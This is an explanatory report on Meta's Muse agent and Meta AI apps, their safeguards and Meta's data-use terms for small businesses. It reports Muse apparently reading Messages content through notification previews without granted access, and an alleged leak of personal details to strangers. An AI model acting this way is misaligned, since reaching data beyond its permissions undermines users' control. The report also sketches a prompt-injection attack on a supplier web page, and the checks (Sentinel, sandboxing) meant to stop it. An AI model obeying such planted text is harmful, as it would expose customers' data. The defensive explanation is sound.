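The Muse agent can order cupcake boxes for the bakery owner, while Meta AI can help compare prices but leaves the owner to place the order. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and added a Mac app and tools for small businesses by the end of the month. At Connect, Meta's annual developer event, Zuckerberg called Muse "the centerpiece of our vision", as *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) reported.

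### What Muse does

People message Muse much as they would a colleague, in its own app or in WhatsApp. They can give it a name and an avatar, and TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reported that they can also adjust how proactive it is. Muse and Meta AI both run on Muse models, so the two products probably differ less in their models than in what Meta lets them do.

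Meta's examples of tasks for Muse at the launch included sending an email, booking travel, negotiating a lower bill and selling a car for more money. Muse can open a browser and fill in forms. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts the user when something changes or it needs approval.

Muse also remembers details users mention only once. If the owner says the café takes no deliveries on Mondays, Muse could bring this up weeks later when someone proposes a Monday delivery. Its memory could go out of date, for example if the café changes its hours, but users can tell Muse to forget things.

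Muse resembles OpenClaw, an open-source agent, but is easier for consumers to use. Bell (2026) tested it for a few days and found "very little learning curve" (*How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*). Ease of use matters for a business with no technical staff, such as a bakery, though an agent that is easy to start using can still do a job badly.

### The virtual machine and Sentinel

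Meta gives each Muse user a separate virtual machine, which it calls Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine is a computer that exists in software, with its own storage and programs, and many can run on one physical server without access to one another's data. The agent runs on the user's virtual machine with its own browser. The machine also stores the user's data and the credentials for any services the user connects.

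This arrangement prevents other people's agents from accessing the bakery's data. Muse can also continue a job when the owner's phone is off, because the work happens on Meta's servers.

A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine but apart from Muse. Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user for permission when needed. Suppose a supplier's web page contains a prompt injection, hidden text telling AI agents to email their users' customer lists to a stranger. Even if Muse obeyed it, Sentinel would still have to approve the email, and Muse is supposed to check with the owner before sending any email.

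Sentinel could make mistakes too. An email to a stranger with 400 customer addresses attached should look suspicious, but a reply to a real customer that mentions someone else's home address might look like ordinary business.

Meta's treatment of passwords is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on an AI system's judgement. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into repeating it. Users can also let Muse read their email without letting it send any, according to *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* in Tom's Guide.

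The virtual machine protects users from one another, but evidently not from Meta. Meta said in September that it would introduce Muse Confidential VM later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". SiliconANGLE pointed out that Muse needs access to far more personal information than Facebook or Instagram has, such as email, finances and health records.

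### One purchase from request to completion

Suppose the bakery is in the United States and needs cupcake boxes. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that stores a shopper's card details. The order and prices are invented, but the process follows descriptions from Meta, Stripe and Schenck.

1. The owner asks Muse for 500 cupcake boxes that cost less than $150 and arrive by Thursday.
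2. Muse makes a plan. It might find the size of the last boxes in the owner's email and then compare suppliers. Once the owner authorises the job, Muse starts work.
3. Muse opens the suppliers' websites in the browser on its virtual machine, and Sentinel checks what it sends to them. The owner can close the app and go back to baking.
4. Muse finds a supplier that charges $138 including delivery. It shows the total in the chat and asks for approval.
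5. The owner approves the purchase.
6. If the supplier accepts Link, Muse pays with the method the owner has saved there. Otherwise, Link issues a virtual card that works only for this purchase.
7. Muse adds the order to its audit trail, a record of what it has done and plans to do.

Stripe says more than a million businesses accept Link. Muse never receives the owner's card details, and the single-use card limits the damage at other shops. A fraudulent supplier could take the $138 but shouldn't be able to charge the card again.

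These protections don't help if the owner approves the wrong boxes. For example, Muse might copy the size from the last order, which was for miniature cupcakes. A total of $138 would look just as reasonable, so the owner needs to check the product as well as the price. Link offers free returns on eligible purchases, but Stripe describes it as a consumer network, so it's worth checking whether business supplies qualify.

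Muse also needs retailers' permission to make purchases on their sites. Just before Connect, Amazon blocked Muse from completing purchases on its site and said that Meta had no authorisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Zhang's (张) Chinese article about the event, *Meta全面押注个人Agent*. Walmart, Best Buy and several other retailers agreed to work with Meta. Zhang also reported that Meta plans to take a small fee from purchases Muse helps to make, which would give the company a reason to prefer an agent that encourages new purchases over one that suggests using what the customer already has.

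Approvals take time, but much less than doing the work. Suppose Muse drafts 100 emails a month that would each take the owner three minutes to write. Writing them would take five hours, while checking each draft for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes. If three drafts contain a wrong price and the owner catches two, one customer gets a bad quote. An owner who approves everything unread saves another 50 minutes but sends all three wrong prices.

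### Muse for Mac

An agent on Meta's servers can't open a price list saved on the owner's Mac. Meta released Muse for Mac on 17 September, nine days after the agent itself (Hall, 2026, *Meta AI launches Muse personal agent, including apps for iPhone and Mac*). At first, people had to join a waitlist open only to users in the United States, according to *Meta Launches Muse on macOS to Take on Apple Intelligence* (Qureshi, 2026).

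The Mac app can work with files, notes, calendars and email on the computer, and it asks permission before sensitive actions. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch description that also includes messages. The owner could ask Muse to find last year's Christmas price list, compare it with the current one and draft an email to regular customers about the changes.

The Mac app makes Muse more convenient but less isolated. The virtual machine separates Muse from other users' agents, while the app gives it access to the owner's computer, which may hold staff records and years of private email.

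The permissions may also cover more than users expect. According to an account in The Verge that Tsai quoted, Muse asked the technology writer Jason Aten about a conversation in Apple's Messages app, although Aten hadn't given it access to messages. When Aten asked how it knew, Muse replied that it had seen notification previews. This is a single case, and an AI system's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong. But if the explanation is right, refusing Muse access to an app may not keep the app's contents from it, because other parts of the Mac display them too.

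In September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a serious flaw in Muse for Mac that could have let attackers exploit the agent. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Coming to Windows PCs* (Blake, 2026) reports that Meta quickly fixed it. Anyone who installed the app that month should check that it is up to date.

At Connect on 23 September, Meta announced that Muse would be able to control any app on a Mac once the user authorised it. Muse could then work through a queue of tasks while the user was away from the computer. Alexandr Wang told the audience that Muse could help run a small business this way.

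Computer control would let Muse use programs that have no connector, such as the bakery's till software. Muse could also finish jobs that Meta AI leaves to the owner, such as pasting a corrected formula into 200 spreadsheet cells. A mistake in the formula would affect all 200 cells, so the owner should keep a copy of the original file.

Muse's need to ask permission can delay its work while the owner is away. If a queued task requires sending an email, Muse has to wait for approval or move on to the next one. The owner can avoid some of the delay by queuing jobs that don't need approval, such as sorting photographs or drafting captions.

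### The two Mac apps compared

Meta's August desktop app suits owners who want advice, while Muse is for those who want to hand over a task. *Meta Launches Desktop App for Meta AI Among New Updates for Creators* described Meta's aim in August as turning Meta AI into a daily work tool, and Meta now promotes Muse in a similar way.

| | Meta AI for Mac | Muse for Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 19 August 2026, in beta | 17 September 2026 |
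| Main use | Answers, advice and drafts | Carrying out tasks |
| Access to the Mac | Files the user attaches and windows the user shares | Files, notes, calendars, email and messages |
| Control of other apps | None, apart from typing dictated text | Announced on 23 September for any app |
| Facebook, Instagram and Meta ads | Reads statistics and suggests changes | Reads statistics, drafts posts and campaigns, and needs approval to publish |
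| Other business software | Google Workspace | Google Workspace, Shopify, QuickBooks and many others |
| Purchases | None | Yes, after the user approves the total |
| Work while the user is away | Scheduled reports and reminders | Longer tasks with several steps |

Muse's extra access helps when a job involves several programs. To chase an unpaid wedding-cake invoice, for example, Muse could look up the amount in the accounts, find the customer's last email and draft a reminder. The access doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether a caption is clear.

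### Muse for Small Business

On 29 September, Meta announced Muse for Small Business, an addition to its existing Muse agent rather than a separate app. *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a set of skills and connectors for the agent, which was then available in the United States and Canada.

The owner can link Muse to a Facebook Page, the statistics of a professional Instagram account and a Meta ad account. Meta AI had gained similar connections six weeks earlier. The bigger change was that Muse can also connect to other companies' services. *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations* (Foroudian, 2026) has the longest list of them. These are some of the connectors, with invented examples of what a bakery might ask.

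| Connector | What businesses use it for | Possible request |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Running an online shop | Which cakes sold best last month? |
| Stripe | Taking payments | Which customers asked for refunds? |
| QuickBooks | Keeping accounts | Is any expense unusually high? |
| Slack | Messages between staff | What did the morning shift run out of? |
| Canva | Making posters and social posts | Turn the Christmas menu into a poster |
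| Figma | Designing websites and apps | Find the latest design for the order page |
| Klaviyo | Sending marketing emails | Draft a newsletter for regular customers |

Foroudian also listed Notion, Asana, Box, Dropbox, Zoom, Granola and HighLevel. *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs* (Hutchinson, 2026) also lists GitHub, where programmers store code. A business can build a custom connector for a service that isn't on the list. Meta also lets outside developers submit connectors, and Wang reported more than 1,500 applications in less than a week. Most small businesses will probably wait for someone else to build the connector they need.

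Meta suggests that owners use Muse to write a growth plan from sales and social media statistics, look for unusual expenses, or study past ads before drafting a new campaign. Muse can also flag emails that need a reply and draft the answers. An owner can set a broader goal, such as "run my business", and Muse will suggest steps towards it. A narrower goal, such as finding every invoice more than 30 days late, is easier to check because the owner can quickly compare the results with the accounts.

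The connectors partly fix a weakness of Meta AI, which lacks data on sales that Meta didn't record. Suppose the bakery ran an Instagram ad for wedding cakes, and Meta recorded two orders from the bakery's website in one month. QuickBooks shows that the bakery sold ten wedding cakes that month. Muse could now tell the owner that Meta recorded only a fifth of the sales.

Muse still couldn't work out how many of the other eight customers had seen the ad. If each cake earns £100 before the cost of the ad, the ad might have brought in anything from £200, which only covers its cost, to £1,000. QuickBooks records who paid but usually not what made them call, and connecting more software would help only if another program had that information. Otherwise, the owner would have to ask customers and write down the answers, which Muse could then add up.

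### Limits on publishing and spending

Meta promises that Muse for Small Business will not publish, send or spend anything without the user's approval. Revell (2026) wrote in *Meta puts popular new tool in hands of small businesses* that the agent could draft ad campaigns and analyse social statistics. Muse can do either job without approval, because a bad draft does no harm until somebody publishes it.

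Approving each action doesn't limit total spending. If the owner approves an ad with a budget of $20 a day and no end date, that approval commits the bakery to about $600 over a month. Muse may not need further approval as the money is spent. The owner can prevent this by giving every campaign an end date and a maximum total.

Approval also works best for actions that are easy to judge. The owner can tell in seconds whether an Instagram caption contains the right price. A growth plan that combines sales, accounts and ad results is harder to judge, since a mistake in one figure could affect every recommendation. Before approving anything based on it, the owner should check two or three of its figures in the software they came from.

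Foroudian noted that Muse can't handle payroll, file taxes or close a business's books, and doesn't replace an accountant. Muse has no shared team licence, so each person typically needs an individual subscription to get all its features. That suits a baker who works alone, but in a shop with five staff, five agents might each store different information about the same customer.

Foroudian suggested that businesses trying Muse start with two or three read-only connections and add more as they come to trust it. The bakery could sensibly start with Instagram statistics and Shopify orders, so that Muse could identify which posts come before busy days without being able to change anything.

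### Doubts about Muse

Most of the early criticism was about Meta rather than Muse's ability to do the work. AppleInsider's *Meta's Muse is now on the iPad App Store. Leave it there* (2026) told readers not to install the app. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, whom Tsai quoted, said that readers most often responded to an article about Muse by saying they would never trust Meta with their personal data.

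Meta defends the product by pointing to its design. Each user has a separate virtual machine, Sentinel checks what leaves it, and Meta promises not to share conversations with its ad systems. Meta's poor reputation doesn't show that these protections fail, but ordinary users can't inspect its servers, so connecting a business's accounts still requires a lot of trust in the company.

Tsai also collected a Bluesky post alleging that Muse had revealed people's personal details to strangers on Facebook Marketplace. One post is weak evidence, but the risk is plausible. A seller's agent may need to share an address with a buyer, and it has to decide which buyer should get it and when. A bakery that lets Muse answer enquiries would face the same problem with customers' addresses and event dates.

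Hale (2026), in *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business*, questioned whether anyone would need the small-business version. Wang has said that plumbers, grocery store owners and farmers already use Muse to run their businesses more efficiently. Those examples suggest some demand, but they come from the executive in charge of Meta's AI and don't include figures for time or money saved.

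A bakery owner could measure how much time Muse saves by giving it one regular chore for a month, such as chasing late invoices, and recording the minutes spent on instructions, approvals and corrections. If the chore used to take four hours and now takes one, Muse has saved three. If corrections take up most of the original four hours, the owner finds out before giving Muse more important work.

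### Muse for Windows

Microsoft announced a Windows app for Muse on 7 October 2026 at an event in San Francisco. Pavan Davuluri, who runs Microsoft's Windows and devices business, wrote on the Windows Experience Blog that the app was "coming soon", as Blake reported. Neither Microsoft nor Meta gave a release date.

Meta does not appear to have released the Windows app by early December. When Muse reached the United Kingdom on 24 November, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) listed versions for iPhone, Android, the web and WhatsApp. The list also left out the existing Mac app, so it is weak evidence about Windows. Until the Windows app arrives, people with Windows PCs can use Muse on the web, where it cannot access files on the computer.

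The Windows app will run with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a sandbox for AI agents that became generally available on Windows 11 the same day. An organisation sets rules for which files and networks an agent can reach, and MXC enforces them while the agent runs. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that companies would soon be able to manage these rules through Intune, Microsoft's service for administering work computers. Microsoft says personal PCs will get the same safeguards.

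The bakery could let Muse open its orders folder but not its payroll folder. If hidden text in an email then tricked Muse into looking for staff salaries, Windows would block it from opening the file. This is a stronger safeguard than an instruction, which Muse might not follow. The Meta AI app for Mac has no such outside limit on how it uses its permissions.

A sandbox doesn't prevent mistakes in the actions it allows. If Muse may read the orders folder and use the bakery's email, it could still send one customer's order to another. The owner would have to catch that mistake when Muse asked for approval. The usefulness of the Windows version will also depend on how much access to files and apps Meta gives it, which Blake noted was still unclear.

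### What became of the Meta AI Mac app

Meta has had two overlapping Mac apps since 17 September, and it doesn't appear to have explained how businesses should choose between them. The Meta AI app was still in beta on 6 September, when the Apple commentator John Gruber described downloading it from Meta's website. Tsai covered both apps on 28 September and mentioned no plan to merge them. Between October and early December, Meta doesn't seem to have announced that it was retiring the older app, taking it out of beta or combining it with Muse.

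The last prominent improvement to the Meta AI app was Muse Voice Transcribe, on 1 September. Later launches have centred on Muse, including an iPad app in October and the Muse Charm, a $299 device dedicated to the agent. The Charm went on sale in limited quantities in early December (Giret, 2026, *Meta Launches its Muse Charm AI Device in Limited Quantities for $299*). This suggests that Muse has become the higher priority, but Meta may still be updating the Meta AI app, since routine updates rarely make the news.

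Meta has reasons to keep both apps. Many people will want help with a caption without giving an agent access to their email, and the older app's dictation is useful even to someone who never asks Meta AI a question. But Muse can now read the same Instagram and ad statistics, so Meta could decide a second Mac work app isn't worth maintaining.

A bakery can prepare for either outcome by saving important reports outside the Meta AI app. If Meta withdrew the app, the owner would lose window sharing and dictation but could still use Meta AI and its account connections on the web and a phone.

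## What Meta may do with the data businesses share

When the bakery owner asks Meta AI about a price list, Meta has to process the list to answer. It may also store the list, train future models on it and use it to choose which ads the owner sees. Meta's general terms allow all four uses for an ordinary chat. Google's rules for data from a connected Google account are much stricter and conflict with what Meta's privacy policy permits.

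### The four uses under Meta's terms

Meta updated its privacy policy on 23 July 2026 to cover AI that takes actions, a day before it released the first email and calendar connections. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the new text with the December 2025 version. The clauses on training and ads had barely changed, and ConductAtlas found only a few altered sentences in August.

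| Data | Answering | Storing | Training models | Targeting ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Yes | For as long as Meta decides it needs them | Yes | Yes in most regions, except on sensitive topics |
| Shared windows | Yes | No separate limit found | Yes, if Meta treats them like other material sent to Meta AI | Same as chats |
| Dictated audio | Yes | No rule found for the Mac app | Unclear | Meta's policy allows it for voice features |
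| Connected Google accounts | Yes | Recent events only for calendars; no limit found for the rest | Meta's policy allows it, Google forbids it | Meta's policy allows it, Google forbids it |

According to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Meta decides case by case how long to keep information, and both people and software may review it. Users can delete their information, but Meta may keep some of it longer for legal or safety reasons.

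Meta reserves the right to use messages and content that people exchange with its AI features to develop AI "for Meta Products and for third parties", so a bakery's chats could help train a model that other companies use. ConductAtlas' *AI Development Using User Content for Meta and Third Parties* (2026) found no opt-out in this clause, though the law in some places gives people a right to object.

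Training is harder to reverse than storage because Meta can delete a saved chat, but a trained model has no separate copy to remove. Models sometimes repeat text from their training data, but mostly text that appeared many times, so a rival is unlikely to extract one bakery's price list. Meta also says it removes duplicates and strips identifying details from some of the data. For most small businesses, the more likely harm is that sharing information breaks a promise to keep it confidential.

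Advertisers describe the audience they want, and Meta chooses who sees the ads without sharing those people's chats with the advertisers. For example, if the owner asks Meta AI which oven to buy, the owner may then see oven ads, but the oven companies don't receive the conversation. Meta also promises never to sell users' information.

### Shared windows and dictated audio

Meta doesn't appear to have published separate rules for windows shared from the Mac app. Its general policy, as quoted by Gizmodo, defines prompts to include "questions, messages, media and other information" that people send to Meta's AI. The text and screenshot from a shared window fit that definition, so the owner should expect Meta to treat them as part of the chat.

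Dictation is less clear because the owner may be writing an email in another program, not asking Meta AI anything. Under its policy, Meta may use content from voice features to personalise ads. The clause on AI development doesn't list that content, but it does cover "interactions" with AI features. Dictation probably counts as an interaction because one of Meta's AI models transcribes it, but Meta hasn't said so.

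The nearest published rule is for Meta's Quest headsets. Meta uses transcripts of what people say to Meta AI on a headset to help improve its products. It may also use stored recordings for training, depending on the user's settings, and trained reviewers may work on them. This rule doesn't apply to the Mac app, but it shows why Meta should explain separately how it uses the app's voice recordings and the text made from them. Until it does, Apple's on-device dictation is a good choice for a confidential letter.

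### The change of 16 December 2025

Meta (2025) announced in October that it would start using people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to choose ads. It already used their activity on its apps, such as the posts they liked, and information from other businesses. In Meta's example, a person who chats with Meta AI about hiking then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots.

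Meta made an exception for religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, and doesn't use conversations about those topics to show ads. The list covers personal characteristics but omits most information a business would consider sensitive, such as debts, profit margins, salaries and customer names. An owner who asks how to pay an overdue tax bill might see ads for loans. Meta didn't extend the exception to training in the announcement.

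Keeping accounts separate offers some protection. Meta combines information across accounts that a user has added to the same Accounts Center, its tool for managing several accounts. If the owner hasn't added WhatsApp to it, chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp won't affect the ads on the owner's Instagram account.

Meta introduced the change in "most regions" and hoped to extend it everywhere. News reports at the time listed the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the exceptions. Different advertising rules could therefore apply when a bakery in London and one in Chicago ask Meta AI the same question.

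Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was not to use Meta AI. Meta pointed users to Ads Preferences, where they can adjust the ads they see, but this doesn't stop Meta from using their conversations.

### Google's rules for connected accounts

When the Mac app came out, Axios reported that Meta's privacy policy lets the company use any data people share, including data from business Google accounts, to train AI and target ads. The policy supports that reading because it allows both uses for content people exchange with Meta's AI features and mentions information from third parties without excluding Google.

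But Meta needs Google's permission to get the data, and Google publishes rules that outside apps must follow when they request data from Gmail, Drive, Sheets and its other work tools. Those rules contradict Meta's general policy on several points.

| Use of Google data | Meta's privacy policy | Google's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training general AI models | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Targeting ads | Allowed | Forbidden |
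| Reading by staff | Allowed in some cases | Forbidden, with exceptions such as security or consent to view specific files |
| Explaining how the app uses the data | In the policy | In the app too, immediately before the user agrees |

Google allows an app to train a model on a user's data if the model serves only that user. Meta could, for example, use the bakery's order records to adapt Meta AI for the bakery, but not to improve the assistant for everyone.

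Axios was right about Meta's policy, but what Meta may do also depends on its terms with Google. If Meta connects under Google's standard rules, it has to follow them even though its own policy is looser. The two companies could have a private agreement with different conditions, but neither appears to have announced one. There is no public evidence that Meta has used connected Google data for ads or general training.

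Google is responsible for enforcing the rules and can cut off an app that breaks them. Meta has a strong reason to comply, because losing access to Gmail and Google Drive would damage its pitch to businesses, but the bakery owner can't check whether it does.

Meta's promises about data from connected apps vary by app. Meta promises never to train its models on Google Calendar data but doesn't mention ads. Meta's *How to connect and use fitness apps with AI glasses* rules out using fitness data for either training or ads. Meta doesn't appear to have made either promise for Gmail, Docs, Sheets or Slides. By contrast, OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that specific limits apply to data from connected Google apps. Meta could remove much of the confusion by adding a similar sentence to its terms.

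Google data can also end up in the chat. Suppose the owner asks which cake sold best, and Meta AI finds in a connected spreadsheet that it was the lemon cake, with 214 sold at £18 each. Meta's policy lets it train on conversations, which include this reply, but the figures came from Google. Google's limits also cover data derived from what an app retrieves, so Meta should keep the reply out of general training. If the owner then types that each cake makes £7 profit, only Meta's terms apply to that figure because it came from the owner.

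The same spreadsheet has less legal protection than it would through the connector if the owner shares it in a window, pastes it into the chat or attaches a downloaded copy. In those cases Meta AI hasn't requested anything from Google, so Google's rules for outside apps don't apply. The connector can, however, give Meta access to far more files.

Before connecting an account, the owner should read the consent screen. Google requires apps to explain any secondary use there, and a link to a privacy policy isn't enough. If the screen mentions only answering questions and creating documents, the owner has a good reason to ask Meta about any other use.

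### Customer purchases that a business reports to Meta

Many businesses were already sending Meta data before they tried Meta AI. For example, a bakery with the Meta Pixel on its website may report what each customer buys. In June 2026, Meta announced that it would use this kind of data to personalise people's Facebook Feeds and Meta AI's answers as well as their ads. The change began in July in the United States and several other countries, according to eWEEK's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026).

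A customer who buys a christening cake might later ask Meta AI for weekend plans and get suggestions for families with babies. This could happen even if the customer has never connected an account to Meta AI or mentioned the cake. Customers can switch off this personalisation, but Meta is withdrawing an older control that let them disconnect such activity from their accounts.

Meta didn't announce that it would train models on the purchases. Still, eWEEK advised businesses to check whether their privacy notices cover the new uses. If the bakery's notice mentions only advertising, it probably needs an update.

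### What Incognito Mode protects

Meta launched Incognito Chat, a private way to use Meta AI, on 13 May 2026. Axios calls it Incognito Mode. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promises that it can't see the conversations and that they disappear by default.

The model still has to process the words to answer them. "Meta can't see" means that Meta's staff and its other systems have no access while it does so. The feature uses Private Processing, which Meta (2025) built for WhatsApp around a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed-off part of a server whose hardware keeps the rest of the machine, and the people who run it, from reading what is inside. Going by descriptions from CyberInsider and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), a question is handled like this:

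1. The user's device checks that the server is running approved software, a process called remote attestation.
2. The device encrypts the question so that only the sealed environment can open it. Another company relays the request, which helps to hide the user's internet address from Meta.
3. The model answers inside the environment, which keeps no record of the conversation afterwards.
4. If the user asks a follow-up question, the device sends the earlier messages again, because the server hasn't saved them.

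This is a much stronger protection than a promise not to read the text, because if the system works as Meta describes, Meta has no readable text to train on or use for ads. TechRepublic noted that the announcement contained no separate training policy, but it matters more whether outsiders can confirm that the system works.

Meta points to a public log, hosted by the internet company Cloudflare, that should let outsiders verify the system. In May, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log and found that 30 were still in their initial state and 10 had never started. TechRepublic concluded that the findings raised doubts about the outside checks at the time but didn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

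Meta has not clearly said whether Incognito Chat works on the Mac. In May it named WhatsApp and the Meta AI app as the places to use the feature, but the Mac version did not exist until three months later. The Mac version reportedly includes everything in the phone app, so it would include Incognito Chat, but the owner should check that the option is there before relying on it.

It is also unclear whether an incognito conversation can use connected accounts. Even if it can, incognito mode wouldn't make those accounts private. For example, Meta stores several months of events from a connected calendar, and that copy would remain outside the incognito session. The safest assumption is that the mode protects only the question and the answer.

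If an employee pastes a customer's details into a disappearing chat, the manager may have no record of what the employee shared. TechRepublic found no mention of audit logs or of legal holds, which stop a company from deleting records it may need in court.

### How the rules for Muse differ

Meta makes stronger promises about Muse than about Meta AI. In *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Constantin (2026) reported that Muse has no ads, that Meta keeps Muse conversations out of its ad systems, and that users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models. The opt-out suggests that Meta trains on interactions by default, so the bakery owner should look for the setting before connecting anything.

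The difference between the products is odd from the owner's point of view. A question about an overdue loan could affect the owner's ads if asked in Meta AI, but shouldn't if asked in Muse. Muse has paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, so Meta can earn money from it without ads, but the advertising promise also covers the free version.

Constantin's main reservation was that the promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system". Meta could change the policy or fail to follow it. The planned Muse Confidential VM is meant to remove that risk.

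The promise also covers conversations, but Meta may learn about a task in other ways. If Muse buys cupcake boxes from a supplier that reports its sales to Meta, Meta could learn about the purchase from the supplier. The owner might then see ads for packaging even though Meta kept the conversation private. Meta would need to exclude purchases made through Muse to prevent this, and it doesn't appear to have said whether it does.

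### A hard case: a client's spreadsheet in a shared window

Suppose the bakery hires a marketing agency and sends it a confidential spreadsheet of the 40 cafés that buy wholesale. For each one, it lists a contact name, the price the café pays and the bakery's profit. An employee at the agency opens the file in Excel, shares the window with Meta AI and asks which cafés are the most profitable.

The window shows 25 rows, so when the employee sends the question, Meta receives the names, prices and profits of 25 cafés. The screenshot may also include the file name and the names of other sheets.

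The employee has consented by accepting Meta's terms, granting the Mac permissions and attaching the window. The agency may have consented too, if it allows staff to use Meta AI for client work. The bakery agreed to give the spreadsheet to the agency, but not necessarily to Meta. The people at the cafés have probably never heard of the agency.

Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, pointed out that Meta's policy covers what users tell its AI about other people. But the policy doesn't give the agency permission to share that information. If its contract forbids passing the file to other companies, the agency breaks the contract as soon as it sends the question, even if Meta never trains on the data. In the UK and the EU, an agency that handles personal data for a client also generally has to follow the client's instructions and get approval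 before bringing in another company to process the data.

The agency can undo only part of this:

- Deleting the conversation removes it from the employee's account, but Meta may keep some information for longer.
- Withdrawing the Mac permissions stops future captures and has no effect on the one already sent.
- Disconnecting a Google account does nothing, because the spreadsheet didn't come through Google.
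- Objecting to AI training, where Meta offers that choice, applies to future training. A 2025 version of Meta's objection form covered interactions with its AI, but only for accounts in the same Accounts Center.

The bakery has even less control because the chat is in someone else's account. It depends on the agency to admit what happened and delete the chat, and the agency should do both promptly.

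The employee could have avoided the problem in a few minutes by replacing the names with "Café 1" to "Café 40" in a copy of the spreadsheet and deleting the contact column. The ranking would have been the same. The bakery might still object to sharing its prices and profits, so the agency should ask first. But a leak of the anonymous figures would do far less damage than a leak of the full list.

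### Meta's defence, its critics and the regulators

Meta argues that people already expect their activity to shape what they see, and that chatting about hiking is no different from liking a page about it. It also argues that learning from conversations improves its AI features. Users get more relevant recommendations, Meta excludes sensitive topics from ads, and nobody has to use Meta AI.

The hiking comparison is reasonable for a hobby but weak for business data. Liking a page reveals a little about a person's own interests, while a spreadsheet shared to get a job done may reveal the prices, debts or addresses of dozens of other people. Leaving Meta AI is also harder for a business that has set up its reports there, and leaving wouldn't help a café whose supplier or agency uses the assistant.

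Critics mostly want a real choice over AI training. Mozilla's *Meta*, a petition against a feed that made some people's AI chats public, called for an easy opt-out from AI training across all of Meta's platforms. Muse's training opt-out partly meets this demand and shows that Meta can offer such a choice. There is no obvious reason to deny it to a business, such as a bakery, that uses Meta AI for the same work.

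No regulator appears to have announced action in 2026 specifically over Meta's use of AI chats for ads or its handling of connected business accounts. When Meta launched Incognito Chat in May, PPC Land noted that the company faced legal and regulatory pressure over its data practices in several jurisdictions. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has been studying chatbots from seven companies, including Meta, since September 2025. According to eWEEK, the inquiry is an industry study of how companies use and share information from conversations, among other topics, and does not accuse Meta of breaking the law.

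## How Meta compares with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the desktop

A business owner who dislikes Meta's data rules can choose from at least three other desktop assistants. When the Meta AI Mac app came out in August 2026, ChatGPT and Claude could already control other programs, and Google gave Gemini the same ability in November. Meta has since put most of its effort into the Muse agent, which does much more than the August app and costs about as much as rival assistants.

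### ChatGPT

OpenAI released a new desktop app for Mac and Windows on 9 July 2026. It combines Chat, which answers questions, with two agents: Work, for office tasks, and Codex, for writing software. OpenAI renamed its previous app ChatGPT Classic, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). In August, OpenAI released a preview for three versions of Linux, as Lojo reported in *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT, Work, and Codex to Linux in Desktop Preview* (2026).

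The new app grew out of Codex. People who already had the Codex app only had to update it, and OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* says their old projects should still be there. By July, more than 5 million people were using Codex each week, and over a million of them used it for work other than software, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent with GPT-5.6 models*. ChatGPT Work gives those people a version of the agent that doesn't look like a programming tool.

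If the bakery keeps 30 supplier invoices in a folder on its Mac, the owner could ask ChatGPT Work to total them by supplier in a spreadsheet. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, ChatGPT on the desktop can use local files and apps directly and open websites in a built-in browser. With the Meta AI app, the owner would have to attach the invoices first. Work can also make slides, documents and small web apps, and repeat a job on a schedule.

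OpenAI introduced computer control in the Codex app in April, at first only on Macs, according to VentureBeat. ChatGPT also has a desktop voice mode, in both Work and Codex, which OpenAI presents as a way to talk to ChatGPT. It doesn't replace dictation that types into any program.

### Gemini

Google's Gemini app for Mac, released four months earlier, is the closest match to Meta's August app. Both are free, need macOS 15 and open with Option-Space. Both let the user share a window, and Gemini also needs Accessibility permission to read a full web page, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Native Gemini AI App for Mac* (2026).

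Google has since added a version for Windows 10 or later, which has fewer features than the Mac version. Google's *Download Gemini for desktop* lists dictation and work with local files as Mac features, with more features coming to Windows over time.

Gemini's dictation does more than Meta's. It tidies speech as the user talks and can also follow spoken instructions about existing text. If the bakery owner highlights a curt reply to a customer and says "make this friendlier", Gemini rewrites the reply, while Meta's app would presumably just type those words. Google's *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities* announced the feature for all Mac users, starting in English.

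For longer jobs, Gemini has a Tasks mode that works in the background and asks the user to approve its actions. Google also offers Gemini Spark, a background agent that can make a budget spreadsheet from invoices on the Mac and update it regularly. Spark launched on the Mac as a beta for people in the United States with Google's most expensive consumer plan, according to Google's *Gemini Spark updates*.

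Gemini for Mac gained computer control on 19 November. Friedman (2026), in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, presented it as a way to automate repetitive work across apps and websites. Levytam (2026), in *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You*, noted that Gemini works in a background window, so the owner can keep using the Mac, and that the feature is for paying subscribers. According to AiSeek's *Gemini gains Mac computer control across apps, files and the web* (2026), the feature started in English in the United States, and users can choose which apps Gemini may open and can stop it partway through a task.

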